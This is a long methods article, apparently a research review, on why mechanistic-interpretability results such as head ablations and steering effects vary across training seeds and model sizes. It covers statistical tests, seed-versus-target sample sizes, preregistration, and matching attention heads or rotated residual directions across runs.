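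Instability also depended on the training algorithm. Half of the architectures used Adam, a standard algorithm, and half used AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, but made little difference in the shallower models with MLPs. It hardly changed how accurately the models predicted text. In the two-cue toy model, weight decay made runs more alike without changing their predictions on ordinary documents. If larger models are also trained with stronger weight decay, comparing them with smaller ones cannot separate the effect of size from that of weight decay.

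### Why totals can agree when parts do not

Training constrains a model's predictions, which depend on the combined output of many components. As with the weights in the two-cue toy model, the heads' contributions can add up to the same total in every run while each head's contribution differs, even in sign. A larger model has more heads, so there are more ways to reach the same total.

Adding up more heads can even raise the agreement between totals when the heads themselves are no more alike. Suppose every head's attention to a token consists of a part that all heads in all runs share, with variance 1, and an independent deviation with variance 12. The correlation between a head in one run and a head in another is 1/(1 + 12), or about 0.08. The correlation between averages over H heads is

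1 / (1 + 12/H)

This gives 0.67 for the 14M model, which has 24 heads, and 0.97 for the 410M model, which has 384. The number of heads can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the real data agreement rose from 0.867 to 0.914 between the 31M and 70M models, which both have 48 heads. Agreement also did not rise between the 160M and 410M models, even though the number of heads more than doubled.

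The residual stream is also a total, since every layer adds to it. This may be why the head-stability study found it more stable than the heads. But the study used cosine similarity for the heads and centred kernel alignment (CKA) for the residual stream. CKA scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs in activation space. The two measures have different scales, so the residual stream's higher score is only rough evidence that it is more stable.

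Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that measures such as CKA give positive scores even for unrelated activations. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width of the activations and n is the number of inputs. The residual stream is 128 numbers wide in the 14M Pythia model and 1,024 in the 410M model, so with the same inputs the chance score can be about eight times as high in the larger model. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers adds to the problem. Two 14M models have 36 pairs of layers and two 410M models have 576, and the highest of 576 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 36.

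To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffle one model's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, and recalculate the score each time. If the reported score is the highest of 576 pairs, each shuffled score must also be the highest of 576 pairs. They count only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. When they applied this correction to image and text models, the apparent rise in overall similarity with size largely disappeared, although the models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours. They compared different kinds of model, not seeds, but the correction is just as necessary when comparing seeds at different sizes.

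### Some runs acquire the ability and others do not

In the results so far, changing model size gradually brings runs closer together or moves them apart. Runs can also divide into groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

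No run passed the test at the smallest size. As the researchers added layers, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. When they widened the models instead, the group appeared at two heads per layer. Beyond that point, most runs either did well or failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs and their accuracy then rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump at whatever size first happened to produce a successful run.

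The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues used the model's loss on the hardest token of each answer, which varies continuously. The groups are therefore not just a product of marking answers as right or wrong.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so one study started from the finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It repeated this with 80 different resets. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two clusters, one near 0 percent accuracy and one at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The runs near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. All the larger model's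 runs scored around 25 percent or better.

However, the larger model also formed two clusters when the mixture contained fewer exam questions. Model size changed the amount of relevant data at which the split occurred. Complete training runs probably differ more than these resets do, since all 80 resets started from the same lower layers.

In another experiment, the larger models varied more. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, which a model can learn to do with the correct grammatical rule or with a cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary verb. They tested 80 seeds on sentences where the two rules give different answers. The three-layer runs clustered around 70 percent, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer runs scored 100 percent and some scored 0. These larger models had enough capacity to follow one rule strictly,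 but which rule they followed depended on the seed.

### Variation can rise and then fall

These experiments measured behaviour, not the effects of interventions. But if an ability depends on a mechanism, the share of runs with that mechanism may change with size in the same way. Suppose that ablating or steering a component has an effect of +1 in a share p of runs, where the mechanism has formed, and −0.2 in the rest. The mean effect is

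p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.2) = 1.2p − 0.2

For any two groups of runs, the variance between runs is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the groups. The distance here is 1.2, so the variance is 1.44 × p(1 − p).

| Share of runs with the mechanism | Mean effect | Variance between runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

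If p increases with size, the mean effect rises steadily, but the variance rises until p = 0.5 and then falls. A team that studied only the first two sizes would conclude that runs of larger models vary more, while a team that studied only the last two would conclude that they vary less. A team that studied only the first and last would see no change in variance, even though the typical effect has changed sign. At p = 1/6 the mean is zero, although no run has an effect of zero.

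With few runs, the smaller group is easy to miss. At p = 0.1, the chance that none of nine runs has the mechanism is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, which is also the chance that all nine have it at p = 0.9. Even if every run at a given size agrees, more runs at that size may therefore include exceptions. Any variance within the groups adds to the figures in the table and makes their rise and fall less pronounced.

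The share of runs that succeed doesn't always rise steadily with model size either. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count, and found that average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. The successful runs became more accurate throughout, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded.

### Few studies measure the sign, and few go beyond one billion parameters

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The PolyPythias comparisons stop at 410M and the head-stability study at 124M. In larger models, researchers have mostly compared outputs across a few seeds.

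The outputs of large models can still vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when all the runs saw the data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports results for three seeds of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model. The share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent across seeds, but the model reasoned in the intended language every time. How much runs differ therefore depends on what one measures, even at a fixed size.

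There is even less evidence about the sign of an effect. Dahiya and Blondin repeated their early-training input edit on nine more 160M runs that differed in seed, data order or initial weights. The effect was positive in all nine, with a mean of +1.076 and a standard deviation of 0.267. The mean is four standard deviations above zero, so the sign looks reliable at 160M. They did not repeat the test across seeds at other sizes.

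*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) compared 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without a short first phase on artificial bracket sequences. Across three seeds, the extra phase changed scores on the BLiMP grammar test by between −0.3 and +0.9 points, while its effect on other benchmarks stayed positive. The sign of a small effect can therefore still depend on the seed at this size. But the study changed the training rather than intervening on a finished model, so it gives little evidence about internal mechanisms. None of these studies measures how model size affects the share of runs in which an internal mechanism has a positive effect.

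### Testing a claim about size

To claim that size changes an effect, a researcher needs several seeds at every size. Detecting a rise followed by a fall requires at least three sizes, and more if the peak could lie between them. The researcher also needs to consider what else changes with size. The 31M and 70M Pythia models differ in width but have the same number of layers and heads, whereas the 160M and 410M models differ in all three. Zhao and colleagues varied width and depth separately so that their effects could be distinguished.

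The models should also be at a comparable stage of training, because a difference between sizes at an early checkpoint could be a difference in training progress. For example, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports that heads that attend to the previous token appear earlier in larger models.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the initial weights produced by the same seed number at different model sizes have no meaningful relation to each other. Seed 3 at 70M and seed 3 at 410M may see the training data in the same order, but this is no reason to expect their mechanisms to correspond. The analysis should therefore treat the runs at each size as independent groups and avoid paired tests, which subtract a seed's result at one size from the result for the same seed number at another.

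The mean and the variance need separate tests, because either can change without the other. For the mean, Welch's t-test compares two groups without assuming equal variances:

t = (difference between means) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s² is the variance of the seed-level means at one size and n is the number of runs. With nine runs per size, the step from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 in the example gives t = 0.48/0.233, or about 2.06, just below the 5 percent threshold of about 2.16. A typical study with nine runs per size would therefore fail to detect the increase, even though the average effect more than doubles.

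Variances are harder to compare. The usual test divides the larger sample variance by the smaller. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the ratio must exceed these values to reach the 5 percent level in a two-sided test:

| Runs at each size | Ratio of variances needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39 |
| 5 | 9.6 |
| 9 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1.8 |

In the example, the true variance at p = 0.5 is only 2.8 times that at p = 0.9. With nine runs per size, a test would usually fail to detect this difference, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the variation stays the same across sizes.

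This test also works badly when runs fall into clusters. If every effect is either +1 or −0.2, the variance of nine runs is largest when they split four to five and smallest, without being zero, when they split one to eight. The larger variance is only 2.5 times the smaller, so the ratio between two model sizes cannot reach 4.4 unless all nine runs at one size have the same effect. The Brown–Forsythe test, which compares distances from each group's median, depends less on the effects being normally distributed, but it doesn't identify clusters either. The researcher should plot every run and, if there are two clear clusters, compare the share of runs in each across sizes.

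Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split between two model sizes at least as uneven as the one observed. If one of nine runs is positive at one size and five of nine are positive at the other, the p-value is 0.13. If the counts are one of nine and eight of nine, the p-value is 0.003.

Comparing variances between model sizes requires two adjustments, the first of which is for measurement noise. The variance of the seed-level means includes noise equal to the variance between targets within a run divided by the number of targets. If the seed-level means have a variance of 0.20, and the 40 targets within each run have a variance of 4.0, noise accounts for 4.0/40 = 0.10, and the other 0.10 is variation between runs. The noise may be greater at one model size than at another.

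The other adjustment is for the scale of the score. If every effect is twice as large in the bigger model, the variance between runs is four times as large, even though the runs differ by the same proportion. Researchers can divide each effect by the model's score before the intervention, if that score isn't close to zero. They should choose between raw and scaled effects before looking at the results.

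## Choosing the claim, the seeds and the targets

"Ablating this head weakens the behaviour" can be a claim about one model, about the average run of a training recipe, about most of its runs, or about a run that nobody has trained yet. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. In the invented example of six models, where the effects were −1.4, −1.1, −0.9, 0.0, +0.1 and +0.7, each claim has a different answer:

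| Claim | Answer in the six models | When a researcher needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in one model | −1.4 in the first, +0.7 in the sixth | Auditing or debugging a model in use |
| Average over runs of the recipe | About −0.43 | Comparing two recipes |
| Share of positive runs | 2 of 6 | Claiming that a recipe reliably produces a mechanism |
| Effect in the next run | Uncertain even in sign | Reusing an intervention after retraining |

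In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) separated the first claim from the others by calling a single trained model an artifact and the recipe behind it a procedure. They released 25 runs of BERT, an older language model, so that researchers could study the procedure. They summarize a procedure by its average over all the seeds it could use. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines its target in the same way and acknowledges that the average may combine different solutions from different seeds.

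A single deployed model can be worth studying for its own sake. If a company has to show that a safety intervention works in the model its customers use, it doesn't need to know the effect in other seeds. It needs many targets but only one training run. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining one model's output is useful for product assurance and compliance, but consider it a limited kind of science because it doesn't explain why training produced the behaviour. The result also applies only to those weights, so the company has to repeat the measurement whenever it retrains the model.

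The two kinds of question are easy to confuse. Biderman and colleagues give the example of data attribution, the search for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and retrained, while others estimate how much each example contributed to the result of one finished run. The results differ because examples that come late in training have more influence, yet researchers often treat both as answers to the same question.

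The average across seeds suits a comparison between recipes, such as training with and without weight decay. But it treats the differences between seeds as noise, so it is the wrong statistic if the question is whether the effect reverses. *DEPART* (2026) had a similar problem when it measured how the performance of seven language models across 54 languages depends on how many tokens a model splits each word into. The direction of the relationship differed between models, so a single pooled estimate was close to zero, and the analysis gave each model its own estimate.

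The share of positive runs is based only on the sign of each effect, not its size, so +0.1 counts as much as +0.7. A developer who retrains often and wants to reuse an intervention needs a prediction for the next run instead. Training more runs makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't make the runs more alike, so a researcher can know the average almost exactly and still be unable to predict the sign in the next run.

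### Repeated measurements of one run

For the last three claims, the number of runs matters most. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) describes a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. The student has one experimental unit, observed a million times. Counting such measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication.

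In language-model research, the sample size can grow very large without any new runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. Treating every response as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold for one of its measurements.

A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Kish, gives the size of the error:

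design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of measurements per run, and ρ is the correlation between two measurements from the same run. In the earlier example of 400 targets in one run, the variance was 0.25 between runs and 1.0 within them, so ρ is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the design effect is 80.8. Since 400/80.8 is about 5, the 400 measurements give about as much information about the recipe as one measurement from each of five separate runs.

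The simplest remedy is Krishnamachari's: reduce each run to one number, here the seed-level mean, and calculate the statistics from those numbers.

### Targets are a sample too

Psycholinguists met a similar problem with words. Their standard analysis allowed for differences between participants but treated the words in the experiment as if they were the only words of interest. In 1973 Herbert Clark argued that individual words have peculiarities, just as people do. If a researcher tests 100 people on the same ten nouns and ten verbs, a difference in reading time may be specific to those 20 words rather than true of nouns and verbs in general. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that a language has far too many possible words and sentences to list, so any set of them has to be a sample.

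Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for only one of the two sources of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

In a study of mechanisms, training runs take the place of people, and targets take the place of words. Nine runs that all have a positive effect on the same 20 names might share it only because of those names. The crossed model, in which every run meets every target, includes both sources of variation. For one model size, it is

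y(s, t) = μ + a(s) + b(t) + c(s, t)

The average μ and the seed term a(s) mean the same as in the earlier model, which had no target term. The target term b(t) is the amount, shared by all runs, by which target t differs from the average. The last term, c(s, t), combines the effect specific to one target in one run with measurement noise. No analysis can separate these two parts when each combination of seed and target is measured only once, as *DEPART* notes for its own data.

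If the three terms have variances Vs, Vt and Vst, then with S seeds and T targets

variance of the mean = Vs/S + Vt/T + Vst/(S × T)

Suppose a pilot study gives Vs = 0.3135, Vt = 0.2304 and Vst = 0.1296. The standard error is the square root of the sum:

| Seeds | Targets | Vs/S | Vt/T | Vst/(S × T) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 0.3135 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 | 0.562 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.1045 | 0.0115 | 0.0022 | 0.344 |
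| 9 | 20 | 0.0348 | 0.0115 | 0.0007 | 0.217 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.0348 | 0.0058 | 0.0004 | 0.202 |
| 18 | 20 | 0.0174 | 0.0115 | 0.0004 | 0.171 |

With nine seeds and 20 targets, the standard error is 0.217. Doubling the targets lowers it to 0.202, while doubling the seeds lowers it to 0.171. Even an unlimited number of targets would leave it at 0.187 with nine seeds. A researcher who treated the original 180 measurements as independent would report a standard error of 0.061.

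Adding a seed takes much more compute than adding a target. Each BERT run took Sellam and colleagues about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, whereas measuring an effect on another 20 names may take minutes, so it makes sense to start with a long list of targets and use the remaining compute for seeds. For a claim about one deployed model, only the targets matter, and the standard error is √((Vt + Vst)/T), which is 0.134 with 20 targets and 0.06 with 100.

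A standard error calculated from the nine seed-level means alone would be 0.189, not 0.217. All nine runs share the same names, so an unusual name shifts all the means together and adds nothing to the spread between them. The smaller figure is correct for a claim about those 20 names, or when the list covers every item of interest, as the 12 months do, but it is too small for a claim about names in general.

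Many researchers fit all these terms at once in a mixed-effects model. If they fit it to the raw scores before and after the intervention, the model must let the intervention's effect vary between runs. A model that lets only the starting score vary assumes that the intervention has the same effect in every run, which is the point in question. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, found that such models can produce false positives at very high rates. Fitting the model to the effect itself, as in the crossed model, avoids this problem.

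Whether to treat models as a sample depends on the claim. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the questions as a sample and the models as fixed. That is right for ranking six named models, but in a study of a training recipe, the runs are also a sample.

### The same targets for every run

If two runs have effects of opposite sign on different targets, the difference may come from the runs or from the targets. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, had to rule out the targets as the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to mathematics problems. One method kept solutions with the correct answer, and the other kept solutions that agreed with a majority vote among eight attempts. The score was the number of problems the model lost the ability to solve divided by the number it gained the ability to solve,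 so a score above 1 means it lost more than it gained.

They had tested seed 0 on 1,163 problems but seeds 1 and 2 on only 175 of them. They therefore recalculated the score for seed 0 on the same 175, which needed no new measurements:

| Method | Seed 0, all 1,163 problems | Seed 0, same 175 problems | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.711 | 0.704 | 0.739 | 0.455 |
| Majority vote | 0.607 | 0.550 | 1.526 | 1.333 |

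The reversal under majority voting remained, so the choice of problems had not caused it. Chance is harder to rule out. On the 175 problems, seed 0 lost 11 and gained 20, while seed 1 lost 29 and gained 19. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.04 for this difference, without correcting for having picked the most different pair of seeds. Accuracy also rose by 4.0 points in seed 0 and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two seeds. These scores measure the outcome of fine-tuning, not the effect of an internal mechanism, but the same problem arises whenever runs have different target lists.

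Xu and colleagues also avoided pseudoreplication by not relying on a test that pools the problems from seeds 1 and 2. That test makes the difference between the two methods look clear (p = 0.0076), but three seeds are too few to treat as a fixed set and pool.

Using the same targets in every run makes comparisons between runs more precise, because whatever makes a name unusual in every run cancels out. With the variances from the planning example and 20 targets, the standard error of the difference between two particular runs is 0.114 if they share a list and 0.190 if each has its own.

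If only the average matters, separate lists have an advantage. Using a different 20 names in each of the nine runs would cover 180 names and reduce the standard error of the average from 0.217 to 0.192. Measuring all 180 names in all nine runs would reduce it to 0.190 and keep the runs comparable. This takes nine times as many measurements but no more training.

### What three seeds can hide

Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds. Three seeds can reveal that an effect's sign varies, but they are too few to show how common each sign is, and often all three will give the same sign. If 30 percent of a recipe's runs have a negative effect, three runs will all have a positive effect 34 percent of the time.

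Peng (2025) repeated experiments that researchers had usually reported from three seeds, using 100 seeds to test how well the three-seed conclusions held up (*Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*). The experiments compare two ways of resampling training data for ensembles of decision trees, which are much simpler than language models. Of 57 comparisons, six were significant at the 5 percent level, and four of those six went in the opposite direction from the three-seed result.

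Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 57 comparisons, so some of the four reversals may be false alarms. The clearest reversal, on Boston housing data, is probably real. The new method reduced the error by 0.19 at seed 1 but increased it by 0.21 on average over 100 seeds, with p = 0.0005. That p-value is still only 0.03 after multiplying it by 57, a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

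The average increase was only 0.34 times the standard deviation across seeds, which explains how a few seeds could mislead. If the differences follow a normal distribution, these are the chances that an average over several seeds has the wrong sign:

| Seeds | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 9 | 15% |
| 30 | 3% |

The calculation depends only on the ratio of the average to the spread, so it applies to language models too. In the planning example, where runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.56, an average effect of 0.19 would be just as hard to detect, even with unlimited targets. Krishnamachari suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum and 30 as a comfortable number. Three runs are too few for a sign test across runs, even if all three effects have the same sign.

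### Decisions to make before measuring

A researcher who has seen the results can usually find a checkpoint, a list of targets or a statistic that makes them look consistent. Writing the choices down first prevents this. For an ablation study on the nine numbered 160M PolyPythias runs, the plan could be as short as this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Sign convention | Score for the right name over the wrong one, after ablation minus before, so a negative effect means that the head helped |
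| Target split | 220 names drawn at random, 40 for finding the head and 180 for measuring its effect in every run |
| Stopping point | Step 143,000 of training, with no runs added after the first look at the results |
| Exclusion rule | Omit a run if it prefers the right name on fewer than 70 percent of prompts before ablation |
| Primary statistic | The average of the seed-level means |

Steering needs a particularly careful sign convention because some methods find a direction without determining which way it should point. If the researcher picks the sign that increases the score in each run, every effect becomes positive and no reversal can appear. The researcher should instead set the sign by what the direction represents, for instance by always pointing it from singular to plural.

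Targets should have starting scores that leave room for an effect of either sign. Xu and colleagues had registered a prediction that majority-vote training would destroy more abilities where the votes were less reliable. On a set of difficult competition problems, only 26 to 30 percent of the votes were correct, yet the model lost nothing. It could solve only eight of the 60 problems before training, so it had little to lose. For their main set, the researchers used one set of samples to choose problems of medium difficulty, then measured the starting score again on fresh samples. This kept lucky or unlucky samples in the selection from being mistaken for a change caused by training.

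Stopping one round earlier would have changed the results of the same study. In the majority-vote run on all 1,163 problems, accuracy fell from 0.605 after two rounds of training to 0.590 after three, while the number of lost problems rose from 59 to 88. The number of rounds therefore needs to be set in advance. So does the number of runs, because a researcher who keeps adding seeds until the result is significant will produce too many false positives.

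An exclusion rule should depend on whether a run is usable, never on the effect measured in it. Xu and colleagues excluded the losses of a model that had begun to write much longer answers. After one round of training, the length limit cut off 65 percent of its answers, up from 16.5 percent, and a cut-off answer counts as wrong. They applied the same criterion to three runs of a reinforcement-learning method, which broke down into endless repetition after one, two and three rounds. Excluding runs also narrows the claim. If two of nine runs fail the check, the average describes only the seven that pass, and the two failures are a separate result.

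The primary statistic should match the claim: the average for a comparison of training recipes, the share of runs with a positive effect for a claim about reliability, or a prediction interval for a claim about the next run. The researcher can also report the others, but shouldn't make one of them primary because it looks better.

Researchers can hold out runs in the same way as targets. If a researcher found the head in seed 1 because its effect there was large, seed 1 is biased evidence about the recipe, and the main analysis should exclude it. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested preregistered hypotheses on 30 fresh seeds. The study trained a model to predict what happens when parts of a small synthetic network are changed. Two registered trends, which linked more interventions to better predictions, had the expected direction in 28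 and 29 of the 30 seeds. The paper also reports that another confirmatory hypothesis, about recovering parts that work only in combination, failed.

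## Matching the mechanism across runs and ruling out artefacts

Before comparing an effect across runs, a researcher has to find the same mechanism in each one. The reliable way is to identify it by what it does, because attention head numbers and direction coordinates don't correspond between runs. Even then, a poor approximation, an unlucky control or a change in prompt wording can reverse the sign of the measured effect.

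### Head numbers mean nothing in another run

The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the model adds their outputs to the residual stream. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 in layer 4 would leave the model's predictions unchanged. Chance therefore determines which head number ends up with which function. The 160M Pythia model has 12 heads per layer, so a researcher who ablates "head 3 of layer 4" in every run will ablate the right head in about one run in twelve, even if that head is always in layer 4. The other effects would come from unrelated heads, and their signs could vary for that reason alone.

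Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on short stories, some of which contained a code word that the model had to recall later. In each run, Xu looked for the heads whose output at the moment of recall became much more varied during training. Each run had a different set. In seed 42 it was four heads in layer 0, the first layer, and in seed 271 it was two heads in layer 6 and two in layer 7. Xu then ablated both sets in both runs:

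| Heads ablated | Recall in seed 42 | Recall in seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The four found in seed 42 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| The four found in seed 271 | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |

The heads found in seed 271 have no role in seed 42, so anyone who tested the same head numbers there would have reported that the mechanism was absent. Xu concludes from the 25.1 percent that both runs use the same four heads in layer 0. This conclusion is less certain, because the random heads for seed 271 came only from layers 6 and 7. Removing any four heads from layer 0 might have done similar damage, and there is no obvious reason why heads with the same numbers should have the same function in both runs.

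### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

If numbers can't establish that two mechanisms are the same, something else has to. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence:

| Correspondence | What the mechanisms share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both runs have a head that attends to the previous token |
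| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | Both heads are about halfway through the network |
| Developmental | When they form | Both heads appear at about step 1,000 |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | Both heads supply information to an induction head in a later layer |
| Configurational | Their place in weight or activation space | Both heads' weights lie in the same region |

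Trott considers only the functional correspondence strictly necessary. The others strengthen the case that two components are the same, and they can come apart, as his study of previous-token heads shows. He took the nine numbered PolyPythias seeds at 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M and ran them on ten stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head he calculated the average attention from each token to the one before it:

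R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous token, and the sum starts at the second token. If the attention values in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, R is their mean, 0.8. Trott tracked the highest R in each run across 16 checkpoints.

Timing agreed closely across runs, but position agreed less well. Strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000 at every size, and the average correlation between two runs' curves was 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are easy to achieve because every curve starts low and rises once. The checkpoints in that period are a factor of two apart, so smaller differences in timing would not show. In the 14M models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and relative depth was not very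 consistent between sizes either. A search confined to the layer where the first run has its head would therefore miss the head in some other runs.

Trott measured attention rather than the effect of removing a head, so the study shows that every run has a candidate head, but these heads may not have the same function. The study of word senses by Rivière and Trott has a similar limit. They identified heads in the main 14M model whose attention to the disambiguating word rose and fell with the model's ability to tell senses apart. The model had come close to its final score by step 2,000, about 1.4 percent of the way through training. They reproduced this developmental analysis in all the 14M seeds, which is good evidence that the timing is a property of the training recipe, but it doesn't establish that ablating the matching heads has the same effect in every seed.

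Their tests of the main model also show that a functional definition can easily be too loose. In "marinated lamb", the informative word comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token will look like a word-sense head. Rivière and Trott therefore subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token, inserted "kind of" between the two words, and tried sentences in which a verb settled the noun's meaning instead. The 14M heads performed poorly under such changes, while several heads in the 410M model kept attending to the informative word. Matching heads on the original sentences alone could therefore pair a general previous-token head in one run with a true word-sense head in another.

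### Rotated coordinates

Directions in the residual stream have a similar problem. The stream is a list of numbers, but training gives no single number a fixed meaning. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the predictions unchanged, apart from details of how the model normalises its activations. Separate runs can therefore store the same information along different directions.

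In a toy example, the residual stream has only two dimensions, and moving along (1, 0) in run A makes a plural verb more likely. If run B's coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees, the corresponding direction is (0, 1), and adding (1, 0) has no effect on the verb. If they are rotated by 180 degrees, adding (1, 0) makes a singular verb more likely. Both runs have the same mechanism, but using run A's vector in run B makes it look absent or reversed.

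When vectors have 512 numbers, as in the 70M Pythia model, a copied vector will usually be almost at right angles to the correct one. The cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. If run B's own vector has an effect of +0.8 and effects are proportional to the cosine, the copied vector will typically have an effect of about 0.035 in size, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

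McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine 70M Pythia runs with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list called a dictionary. McCann measured how well one run's dictionary could reconstruct another run's activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Without any correction, the mean score ranged from −2.11 to +0.75 across layers and was below zero at every internal layer from layer 2 onward.

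McCann then ran both models on the same text and found the rotation R that brings their activations closest together:

R = the rotation O that minimises ‖A_B × O − A_A‖

A_A and A_B are tables with one row per token position and one column per number in the stream, after subtracting the averages. After this single rotation, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations had an average distance of 31.99 from "no rotation", compared with 32.00 expected for random rotations.

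The high scores overstate how well the features match. In a toy version of the experiment, random numbers with the same averages and correlations as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when they carry none of the original content. A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two runs rose from at most 0.075 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore accounts for much of the mismatch, but a substantial part remains unexplained.

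McCann also trained a separate dictionary on each run and compared the feature directions without rotating them. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the runs' coordinates were randomly rotated relative to each other, the best match among about 4,000 features should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The dictionaries may have started from the same initial values and stayed close to them, which would produce similar directions whatever the models had learned. Similar dictionary directions alone therefore don't show that two runs share a feature.

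The evidence on steering is weaker. McCann made three steering vectors from one run, each by subtracting the average activation on one set of 20 sentences from the average on a contrasting set, such as negative sentences from positive ones. When the vectors were added to other runs without rotation, they changed the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but measured it with KL divergence, which is never negative and so can't show whether the effect changed sign. McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors before reusing them, but reports no steering results with rotated vectors.

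### Carrying a vector over or finding the mechanism afresh

A researcher can either take a vector from one run, rotate it to align with another run and test it there, or find the mechanism independently in each run. Transferring the vector shows whether a developer could reuse an intervention after retraining, and how far the two runs share a geometry. Most claims about a training recipe instead concern whether it produces a mechanism with a given function and what effect that mechanism has in each run, which a researcher can learn by finding the mechanism independently.

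Carrying a vector from one run to another can give a different result from searching afresh in each run. A carried vector may fail because the rotation was poor, even though the second run has its own version of the mechanism. A fresh search may succeed in every run even though no single vector works in all of them. Anyone who carries vectors over should fit the rotation on a large sample of ordinary text that contains none of the held-out targets. A rotation of 512-dimensional vectors has 130,816 free parameters, so it can fit a small sample closely by chance.

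### A matching procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether steering along a singular-to-plural direction changes the verb in nine runs of the 160M model. The researcher has 220 nouns and uses 40 as selection items, only to find the mechanism, and the other 180 as held-out targets.

1. **Define the mechanism by its function.** Here it is the direction in a middle layer that separates plural subjects from singular ones. The definition must not mention the effect to be measured. If it were "the direction that makes plural verbs more likely", a reversed effect would be impossible by definition.
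2. **Locate it in each run on the selection items.** With 30 of the 40 nouns, the researcher subtracts the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural ones. The vector's length should be the same fraction of the typical activation in every run, so that the doses are comparable.
3. **Fix the orientation by a rule.** The vector always points from singular to plural, whatever it does to the verb.
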